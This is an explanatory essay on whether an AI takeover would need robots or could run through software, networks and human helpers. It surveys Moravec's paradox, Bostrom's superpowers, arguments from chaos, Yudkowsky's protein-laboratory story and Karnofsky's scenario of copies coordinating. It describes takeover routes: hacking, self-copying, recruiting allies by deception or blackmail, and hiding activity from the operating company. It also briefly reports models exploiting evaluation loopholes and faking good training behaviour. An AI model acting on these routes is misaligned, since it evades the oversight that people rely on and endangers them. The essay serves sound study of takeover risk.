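# What AI can and cannot do better than people, and whether an AI takeover would need robots

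## The question and the terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power that people cannot take back. People who study the possibility disagree about whether software alone could cause one or whether AI would first need robots. The answer depends partly on which kinds of problems AI handles better than people, what software can already do through networks and human helpers, and how much human labour machines could replace.

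A common objection is that a computer has no arms or legs, so it cannot hurt anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this objection as "AI Has No Body" and answers that a body is one channel of influence among several, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. People also get things done without using their own strength. A homeowner with a telephone and a bank account, for example, can get a new roof without climbing a ladder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

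The reply is sound but limited. A prisoner who runs a gang shows that a person can get physical things done by commanding others. But this works only if the gang exists, someone carries the messages, and the members keep obeying. The reply therefore applies well to some of the things an AI might do and poorly to others, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Actuators and physical channels

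An actuator is a device, such as a motor, a valve or a robot arm, that turns a signal into physical action. NIST, the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, defines it as a device that converts energy (from electric current, hydraulic fluid or compressed air) into motion, and describes it as the mechanism by which a control system acts on its surroundings. The control system may be software or a human. NIST also defines actuators more loosely for internet-connected devices, as any part capable of "changing something in the physical world", which would include a lamp even though nothing in it moves.

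Even the looser definition excludes the gang. The broader term "physical channel" covers any route by which software changes the physical world. There are four main channels.

Robots are the channel that most people think of first. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee describes an ordinary robot he saw on a university campus, a box on wheels that delivers lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour.

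Networked machines are far more common than robots. NIST's *IoT Definitions* (2023) defines such a device as having at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi. A phone-controlled thermostat meets this definition. So does a good deal of heavier equipment, since NIST's examples of such systems include smart electric grids and smart factories.

Laboratories that take orders are another channel. A biologist can type a DNA sequence into a supplier's web form and receive the molecule by post days later, without touching the equipment that made it.

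People who follow instructions are also a physical channel. For example, an app can get a package delivered by telling a courier where to cycle, even though the courier does all the physical work.

How much a channel matters depends on what it connects to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, singles out three features of an AI system's surroundings. Criticality is the importance of the systems it deals with, so a power grid is more critical than a thermostat. Access covers the resources and connections through which it can have an effect, and permissions are the actions its operators have authorised, such as running code or making payments. A customer-service chatbot and a system with control of a cloud-computing account might contain the same model, but only the second could rent more computers for itself.

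### AI agents, superintelligence and takeover

A chatbot answers a question and stops. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an account. If asked to arrange a conference, a chatbot would list suggestions, while an agent could look up venues, email them, compare the replies and pay the deposit. Both may use the same underlying model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the surrounding software gives the model tools and memory and lets it keep working without supervision, so autonomy is a property of the whole deployment and not of the model alone.

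A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It doesn't need physical skill to qualify, so it might be unable to load a dishwasher. Many arguments about takeover concern what such a system could do with only thought and an internet connection. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that narrower systems can also do serious damage if enough people deploy them or if they sit in a critical position, but they add that this does not establish that such systems could end humanity or permanently disempower it.

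Takeover is the hardest of these terms to define, and Cotra, who studies takeover risk professionally, concedes that what counts as one is confusing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as the case where AI systems "wholly disempower the humans who are trying to control them". The definition at the start of this section, power that people cannot take back, has the same central idea and leaves open whether anybody dies.

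The phrase "loss of control" often appears in place of "takeover", but it has a broader meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A program that had copied itself onto rented servers around the world might fit that description without ruling anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three forms of power over people that Bales distinguished in 2024, all defined without mentioning a body: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

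### Four outcomes and what each needs

At least four bad outcomes are worth distinguishing because they differ greatly in what they physically require. Much of the confusion about whether robots would be needed comes from treating these outcomes as one event.

Serious harm requires the least, since one channel is enough, and that channel can belong to somebody else and may have to work only for a moment. Even a system with no tools can cause harm if a person acts on its bad advice. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics, which bring food and medicine, so a fault in one can spread to the others. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single action could start such a cascade, after which the AI need not remain active. They also insist that anyone who predicts a cascade must explain what starts it, how it spreads and why the safeguards fail, because a connection between two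 systems does not show that failure will spread from one to the other.

An AI that took power while people still did the work would need a functioning economy and lasting control over the people in it, but it would not need robots. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could robustly control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, grants that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. This outcome seems to depend mainly on whether people would obey, or at least not resist effectively. Control need not begin with force, since institutions might hand over one decision after another until they no longer had a practical way to reverse the arrangement.

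To kill people without surviving itself, an AI would need great destructive reach but would not have to keep anything running afterward. Killing everyone would take extraordinary reach, since people live in scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. Power stations would then lose their crews, and the AI's computers would eventually shut down. Cotra observes that AI systems which wiped out humanity before they could sustain themselves would be "taking themselves down with us". That gives an AI with long-term plans a strong reason to wait until it can sustain itself. It is less reassuring if the AI places no value on its own survival, misjudges its position or has been directed by a human to kill.

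Surviving and growing without people is by far the most demanding. Machines would have to repair the power lines, mine the raw materials, make the chips and put up the buildings that house them, indefinitely. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could do this together with their machines and industry. Robots are the obvious way to do the work, although other machinery might conceivably take their place.

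A security researcher who says AI could take over without a single robot and a factory engineer who says it would need many millions can both be right. The researcher means an AI that governs living people, while the engineer means one that has to keep electrical transformers working after those people are dead. Lee holds something close to both views: he expects robots capable of replacing human labour to take decades, and he thinks AI could rule through willing humans ten years or more before those robots arrive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which the researcher David Dalrymple makes a similar distinction, putting human extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5.

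### What the evidence can show

An argument can show that something is possible if its premises hold. One coherent route to takeover refutes the claim that no route exists, and a flaw in that route doesn't rule out the others. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a takeover is possible, but harder to show that it is likely, particularly when the story has many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the initial failure, its spread, the collapse of each safeguard and the loss of any chance of recovery all need separate support. For example, good evidence that an AI can break into a computer does little to show that it could keep control of a country.

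A test shows what a particular system did under set conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two experiments, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) used software tools. These experiments show that the models could use tools in the settings the experimenters chose, but they do not establish that the models could reliably run critical infrastructure. Success in a test is usually more informative than failure, because a system that completes a task can do it at least under those conditions, while a system that fails may have lacked time or the right tools, or may have held back. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

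An incident involving real machines and people can settle whether something is possible. It gives little evidence of how often that thing happens, because nobody counts the times the same system, with the same access, did nothing wrong. The account also often comes from an interested party. For example, much of what Bengio and colleagues report about criminals and states using AI in cyberattacks rests on analyses by AI companies.

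Counts of machines in use measure how much equipment exists, but not what it can do or who could gain control of it. Cotra says that manufacturers already produce humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but that these robots are not very useful yet.

Cotra and Lee use the same definition to forecast when AI could keep itself going without any humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Since they share a definition, clearer wording would not reconcile their forecasts. Both numbers are expectations rather than measurements, so the reasons behind them are more useful, as are the signs that each forecaster agrees to watch. These include the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots that factories produce, both of which other people can check.

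## Arguments about which problems favour AI and which favour people

In 1951 ten psychologists advised the American board planning the country's future air traffic control. One question was which jobs to leave to pilots and controllers and which to give to machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) answered with a list of eleven abilities, and engineers were still citing the list sixty years later.

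The psychologists thought people were better at detecting very faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part when needed, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a general rule) and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation) and doing many things at once. Some of this was based on measurement. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, far longer than an autopilot would need. The psychologists admitted that other parts were little better than informed opinion.

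They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build, and several items in the human column have since become doubtful. Their example of pattern recognition was picking out your own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, but computers became good at recognising objects around 2012. On storing and recalling information, Ege Erdil points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. It is hard to think of an item that has moved the other way. A list like this goes out of date unless it explains why some abilities are harder to build than others.

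### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult level, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is Moravec's paradox, that computers can often easily do reasoning that people find hard, but not the perception and movement that people find easy. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls that programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. The contrast became clear in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, while the reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen.

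Moravec argued that natural selection has made people superb at seeing and moving because animals have been doing both for about a billion years. Abstract thought, he thought, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly and with effort, so they overestimate how difficult it is.

Erdil notes that a skill's age cannot be the whole explanation, because animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still do it far faster. He adds that being better at the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to record, whereas by his figures the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, so he reasons that evolution must have worked on the brain's general design and on how it learns. Erdil estimates that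 leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and much more data. He concludes that where people still do better, their brains must have better learning methods, and he expects those in skills that are both old and vital.

The amount of data matters because it can compensate for poor learning methods. A language model can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. They equate this to 5 million years of the worker's reading, but their figures imply roughly 500,000. Nobody has a comparable amount of data on what a plumber feels with their hands.

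Erdil suggests a rough test for which jobs AI will take over first. If the best people are far better at a skill than the average person with the same training, evolution probably has not optimised that skill much, and AI should reach it early. Research productivity can differ tenfold between people, while metabolic efficiency does not. On this basis he expects AI to take over abstract research, software engineering and much digital art before it can replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs need little dexterity, so he does not count them among the jobs protected from AI. He calls this picture speculative.

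*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site Normal Tech, disputes that the paradox exists. Testing it would mean comparing how hard a sample of all tasks is for people and for AI, and according to the essay nobody has done this. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, but AI researchers spend little time on these. They work mostly on tasks where people and machines differ, and among those tasks the paradox is bound to look true. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it, using fast graphics chips and ideas that researchers had largely worked out by the 1980s. The essay warns that robotics could surprise people in the same way.

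This is a good objection to using the paradox as a law of nature. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about data, and the same essay proposes another explanation that fits chess and law better than evolution does. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once, and with certainty, who won each, whereas no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out straight away which were good. If feedback explains the difference, AI should do well wherever somebody can score an attempt easily, whether or not the skill is ancient. A robot that could practise easily and get reliable scores might then improve quickly too, and researchers can check this with tests of robot dexterity.

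### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, picked out six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take power. The uses in the table below come from *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for readers of the book. The right-hand column is an inference from the kind of work involved.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control | What it needs besides a screen and a network |
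|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Little for better code, but chips and electricity if progress depends on scale |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Nothing to draw up a plan, some physical channel to carry it out |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people's actions | People who respond |
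| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping control | A vulnerable machine within reach |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Experiments, laboratories and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Nothing for digital work, machines or workers for physical goods |

Hacking and social manipulation come closest to working through a screen alone. Technology research is furthest from it, because somebody has to build and test a new weapon, for example, before it can be used. But an AI need not start with all six skills. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that a very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking could obtain the money to pay them. One strong skill could therefore help an AI gain several of the others, provided that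 some people were willing to help or some computers were vulnerable.

Barak and Edelman went through the same list and were less impressed. They argued that hacking, research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, and that a society can have superb engineers without being ruled by them. They suspected that gains in intelligence amplification would come mainly from more hardware, so rewriting code would soon hit a limit. They doubted that manipulation scales with intelligence, since a clever adult can still fail to persuade a dog to give up a bone. Most of their 2022 essay is about why AI may have no great advantage in strategy, the remaining item on the list.

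### Barak and Edelman's argument about strategy

Barak and Edelman start by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. A bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper can be judged on its own merits when it is finished, but a ten-year plan for a company can be judged only after the company has carried it out. They count AI systems that do the first kind of work as short-term AI, even when those systems drive cars or trade shares. A long-term AI is one whose behaviour, in hindsight, is best explained as pursuing a goal on the scale of taking over the world.

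They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful long-term AI. However, it would be competing against people who have short-term AI to write their code, secure their networks and check their plans, rather than against people as they are now. For the long-term AI to win, a stronger claim has to be true, that in several key fields *only* AI systems with long-term goals can be powerful. Otherwise people could match it without building anything that had such goals.

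Their main reason for doubting this is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but for a date months away, both do about as well as the historical average. If companies and countries are similarly hard to predict, a brilliant planner and a competent one will make equally poor ten-year forecasts.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways of running a firm. An AI adviser might recommend selling at a loss and justify it by a measure the directors understand, such as market share. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through thousands of possible replies. The directors would have to obey blindly for years before they learned whether the strategy had worked. Barak and Edelman think that savvy boards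 would refuse, and that such strategies would seldom work because the world is less orderly than chess.

They also argue that when a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting any useful training signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, a run of 50 steps reaches the end about once in 200 attempts (0.9 to the power 50 is about 0.005). AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try again, but a company can't. Of all their premises, this one depends most on the training methods of 2022.

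Barak and Edelman took their evidence on human leaders from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, using occupational averages from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it, economists 1.0, lawyers and judges 0.9, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

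These numbers are weak evidence that intelligence isn't key to running a company. No occupation in the table comes near three standard deviations, so the same reasoning would show that intelligence isn't key to medicine either. The gap between lawyers and big-firm executives is tiny. Among executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, as one would expect if intelligence helped (or if boards merely preferred clever candidates). The figures do show that running a large Swedish company doesn't require very high test scores.

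Readers who replied to the essay online argued that if leaders also need charm, luck and stamina, selecting for those traits will lower their average test score even when intelligence helps at every level. They also argued that we can learn little about a system well outside the human range from differences among people. One reader said of the dog and the bone that a person is much better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can think of offering something tastier.

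Other replies questioned the argument's structure. Firms may find that systems trained on real outcomes outperform those trained only on work that supervisors can check, and competition would then push everyone towards longer horizons. A system might also acquire a long-term goal by accident and perform well in training in order to keep it, although some participants thought this speculative. Another reader observed that wealth and technology, unlike weather, can keep accumulating for a very long time, so early advantages need not disappear. One of the two authors answered that simple rules capture such steady trends about as well as elaborate ones, which suffer more from noise. He also defended treating hacking as short-term work, since anyone can check whether a break-in succeeded.

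The most important reply for takeover is that an AI doesn't need a grand strategy. If it is better than people at short, checkable work, it can combine such tasks into simple plans, such as breaking into computers, copying itself and acquiring money. Barak and Edelman answer that people could use short-term AI to secure those same computers. The disagreement is then about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and whether people's AI tools reliably do what their owners want, rather than about how far ahead anyone can foresee events.

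Some of these arguments can be tested. Forecasting contests compare how well people and AI predict uncertain events. Time horizons measure how long a task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

### The limit that chaos sets on prediction

Barak and Edelman used "chaotic" loosely. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use the mathematical meaning in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). In a chaotic system, small errors in knowledge of the present grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson consider a mind that has unlimited memory and computing power but still has to obey physics. Even with perfect equations, its predictions of a chaotic system could fail because its measurements are never perfect.

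The length of a useful forecast follows in a few lines. Let the initial error be *e₀* and let errors grow at rate *λ*, so that after time *t* the error is

*e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt)*

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, *E*. Setting *e(t) = E* and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

*T = ln(E / e₀) / λ*

Because of the logarithm, even a large gain in measurement accuracy extends the forecast only modestly. Suppose errors double every two days. Then *λ* is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate multiply *E / e₀* by 1,000, which adds ln 1,000 / 0.35, or about 20 days. To gain another 20 days, the forecaster needs measurements a thousand times better again. According to Heninger and Johnson, real weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when past averages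 for the place do better.

The path of a pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it strikes one of the round disks on the table. After twelve strikes the uncertainty has grown roughly 240 million times, so an error the width of an atom becomes as wide as a disk. Quantum physics prevents anyone from knowing the starting point much more precisely than that, so extra intelligence cannot make the thirteenth bounce predictable.

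Chaotic systems can still be partly predictable. Often the long-run averages are stable even though nobody can say what will happen on a given day, as with climate, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In other chaotic systems, even the averages drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also accept that many tasks undoubtedly leave plenty of room to do better than people.

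Their most relevant suggestion is that no AI could forecast exactly how a person will react if the whole brain amplifies tiny disturbances. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the sort of plan that would fail if people were this unpredictable. An AI confined to a box makes one remark, the listener speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a chain of events beyond human understanding ends in catastrophe. That plan works only if every step goes as predicted, whereas a fraudster who emails a million people needs only a few to reply, and it doesn't matter which ones. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter agreed that chaos rules out forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead but said it would be crazy to expect that anyway.

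### Acting without predicting far ahead

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that these arguments prove too much, since people can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they plan and build successfully. To show that a superintelligence could do no better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is to find, and that there is no way to work around the unpredictability that remains.

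One way around the difficulty of predicting a chaotic system is to control it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright and make it predictable. The reply quotes a remark that it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." But the pendulum stays up only because a motor is shaking it. Control requires a physical way to act on the system with enough force, so an AI that can only observe cannot use this method.

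Quick reactions also reduce the need for foresight. In the example where errors double every two days, an agent that measures again every six hours lets the error grow by only about 9 per cent before it can correct course. It needs to forecast only as far as its next chance to act. This suits software, which can check many sensors much faster than a group of people can meet to decide. This speed advantage weakens Barak and Edelman's conclusion a little, because people who use AI tools can react as quickly only if they stop approving each step themselves.

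An agent can also choose plans that work across many futures. Someone who carries an umbrella does not need to know when it will rain. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that an AI asked for plans would likewise offer ones that do not depend on unpredictable things. Heninger observed that good pinball players try to avoid the chaotic parts of the table, and a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way.

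Chaos rules out a hundred-step plan that goes exactly as intended, but it still allows for an opponent that acts quickly and keeps several options open.

### Features that favour AI and features that favour people

Writing software has nearly all the features that, according to these arguments, favour AI. Tests return a clear pass or fail in seconds, so feedback is quick and results are easy to check. A failed attempt usually does little harm, and the programmer can restore the previous version. There is plenty of public code to learn from. Also, once a model can do the job, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas each new human programmer has to learn the trade from the beginning.

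Repairing the plumbing in an old house has few of these features. The plumber has to work by touch in a space not designed for the job, and a mistake can flood the kitchen. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which workers pass on through practice and have never written down, so a model has little text to learn from. Fitts and colleagues described something similar in experienced air traffic controllers, who handle new kinds of emergency by drawing on others they have seen or heard about. People's advantage here could shrink if they began recording such work in detail, or if robots could collect the experience for themselves.

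These writers disagree most about running a large company. Barak and Edelman think AI will have little advantage there because feedback is slow and ambiguous. By Erdil's test, large parts of the job are a good target for AI, because the skill is new in evolutionary terms and people do it badly, with enormous differences between the best and the rest. He agrees that data will be scarce. Slow feedback deprives AI of the millions of scored attempts that made it so strong at chess, but it doesn't make people good at the job.

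Both sides expect people to keep the top posts for a while, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Erdil cites compelling social and legal reasons for human managers, and Barak and Edelman say boards won't trust what they can't evaluate. Legal standing and trust are real advantages, since somebody has to sign the contract and answer for it in court, but they are also the easiest advantages for people to lend to an AI. A manager can keep the legal standing and still leave the decisions to the software by approving whatever it recommends.

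## Arguments about whether a takeover needs a body

If a manager approves whatever the software recommends, the software is in effect directing the manager's staff. Most of the argument about whether a takeover needs a body concerns how much an AI could do through people in this way, and when it would need robots of its own.

### Yudkowsky's laboratory story

In a classic story by Yudkowsky, an AI with an internet connection learns to design proteins. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories, which make the proteins and ship them. The AI then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* retells the story on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research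 Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute wanted a longer list of ways an AI could get from an internet connection to command of physical resources, preferably ways that relied little on advanced nanotechnology.

If the story worked, it could lead to any of the four outcomes. According to Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, nanotechnology would let an AI stay hidden until the last moment, kill everyone before anyone responded, do without human workers, build up its machinery in weeks, and move its own thinking onto better hardware than chips. The machines at the end of the story are tiny robots, so the AI does get bodies, but it gets them late and makes them itself.

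The argument depends most on the premise that an untested design would work almost the first time. Software has become good at predicting how a protein will fold, but a protein with the right shape is far from a machine that takes instructions and builds other machines. New drugs go through years of trials because nobody can calculate everything a molecule will do in the body. An AI that ignored safety could skip some of these trials, but it would still have to find out whether its product worked. That takes experiments, precise equipment and hands-on experience, and a helper with a few vials has none of these. Living cells show that molecules can copy themselves and build things, but nobody has shown that an engineer could make general-purpose factories out of them.

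One reader of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* mocked AI takeover stories by writing one set in 1920. An AI sells arithmetic over the telephone, no human clerk can compete, and it ends up doing the accounts of every big company and ruling the world. The reader's point was that the technology needed to build such an AI would also have given everyone else cheap calculators. Stories about nanotechnology have the same weakness if they give the AI a later century's tools and its opponents only today's. The AI would need a lead over everyone else, including people who use AI tools of their own.

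Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step, and Yudkowsky's story has at least six steps: the design is right, the laboratories fill the order, a helper cooperates, nobody notices, the first machine works, and it leads to better ones. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole story would have a chance of 0.8 to the power 6, or about 26 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. By the same arithmetic, three independent routes with a 26 per cent chance each would give about a 60 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Real routes aren't independent, since better monitoring might block several at once, but refuting one story does not rule out the others.

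### People, accounts and networks

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they say that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They also list more ordinary means, such as paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just asking them for help. An AI with direct internet access could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker does from a computer. It could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI companies might put their systems in charge of robot fleets anyway. They think today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so a clever enough AI would already have usable bodies available.

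Their evidence that people would cooperate is suggestive. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many users demanded it back, although it had not tried to recruit them. A language model also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. But turning up took only an evening, and nobody in the crowd had to act against their own interests. An AI that wanted to govern people would need them to keep obeying for years, even after some had worked out what was happening.

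Lee doubts that software can win that kind of loyalty. Answering readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and easier face to face than by telephone or in writing. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. The GPT-4o users became attached to a system they had never met, which counts against this view. One of Lee's readers also questioned whether large organisations are good at resisting phishing, where fraudsters send messages that look official.

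An AI might not have to persuade anybody. Another reader of Understanding AI described an Amazon warehouse where a computer tells people which goods to take off the shelves and pack. Whoever controls the computer decides what goes where, and the packers may not suspect anything. Mapping software could also send large numbers of drivers into traffic jams. Lee thought these were good examples but couldn't see how to get from traffic jams to taking over the world. They do make serious harm plausible, provided that people keep trusting a system after someone else has seized it. People could easily do that for a day, but they are much less likely to do it for a year.

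Readers of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* also raised the difference between damaging a machine and making it do useful work, which is much harder. One thought the most likely route was a chain of break-ins, in which each computer the AI seized helped it reach more, until it was operating factory robots. Another pointed out that Stuxnet, the software that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, did not let anyone run the country's nuclear programme remotely.

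A third reader suggested that an AI able to threaten mass death could gain control by demanding obedience. This kind of blackmail would not require robots, but people would have to believe the threat. If the AI still needed people to keep its servers running, carrying out the threat would also endanger the AI.

Other suggestions involved no threats. An AI might give such good advice that the people and organisations that followed it grew richer and more powerful than those that did not. It might run a very successful company, perhaps one that makes weapons. Someone objected that a chief executive can act only within the role that others recognise, so an AI in that position could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists to mass-produce nerve gas. These routes lead to takeover only if people can no longer, in practice, ignore the advice or dismiss the chief executive, which is a question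 about institutions that advances in robotics would not settle.

### Karnofsky's case without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and assumes that they do, and that they coordinate with one another. In his scenario, each system can do about what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer, and the danger comes from the number of systems.

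Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that produced the first such system could afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky bases his numbers on Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power a transformative AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total running time that the training budget would buy is therefore

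*10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds*

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The developer could run 300 million copies for a year. That would be over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Copies don't sleep, so if they worked round the clock, they would put in as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees working 2,000 hours a year.

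The number of copies depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running a copy. Karnofsky chose his figures to fit an AI that arrives around 2036, and he says the report's central figures would give even more copies. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there would be 30 million, which is still a very large workforce. The number running at once also depends on how long training took. It would be about 317 million if the computers finished training in a year, but about 106 million if they needed three years.

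Copies of one AI system would be less varied than 300 million people, who would notice different things. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems built on the same model can make the same errors, so a flaw in one copy's plan might be in every copy's plan. But Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to agree on a plan, and they might find that easier than people would.

The AI systems could then earn money by writing software, doing research or trading in financial markets, and use it to buy or rent computers to run more copies of themselves. They could also find ways to run each copy more cheaply. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to billions of copies and a virtual economy at least as large as the human one.

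People could still switch off the computers, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI. He argues that the systems would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, the systems would look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories.

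The systems could get one with the help of human allies, whom they might win over by deception, threats or a sincere promise of better treatment once AI was in charge. The systems would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. On paper everything would belong to people, so the authorities might notice nothing unusual. Or the systems could exploit security holes in the company that ran them, so that its managers saw what looked like ordinary profitable work while the computers did something else. If AI already operated a lot of military equipment, it might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

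Once established, the headquarters could earn money, buy more computers and build factories. It might acquire enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries. Its systems could manufacture robots with hidden remote controls, working with people who might not know whom they were helping. In the last step, AI systems around the world, including many that people relied on for help, would act together with the headquarters.

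Karnofsky argues that making very few AI systems would not remove the danger. There would then be plenty of computers to rent and little competition for them, which Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then find human allies to rent the rest of the computers it needed. From the outside, the operation might look like a small financial firm.

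Karnofsky's argument is mainly about the second outcome, in which AI holds power over living people, though he thinks AI could also kill everyone. The takeover he describes needs no robots at the start but does need them later, when the headquarters builds factories and military equipment. The argument depends heavily on the AI systems coordinating. If different companies' systems were loyal to different owners, or reported one another, the 300 million copies would not all be on the same side. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if all the systems have goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate against us, which is true but restates the argument's premise.

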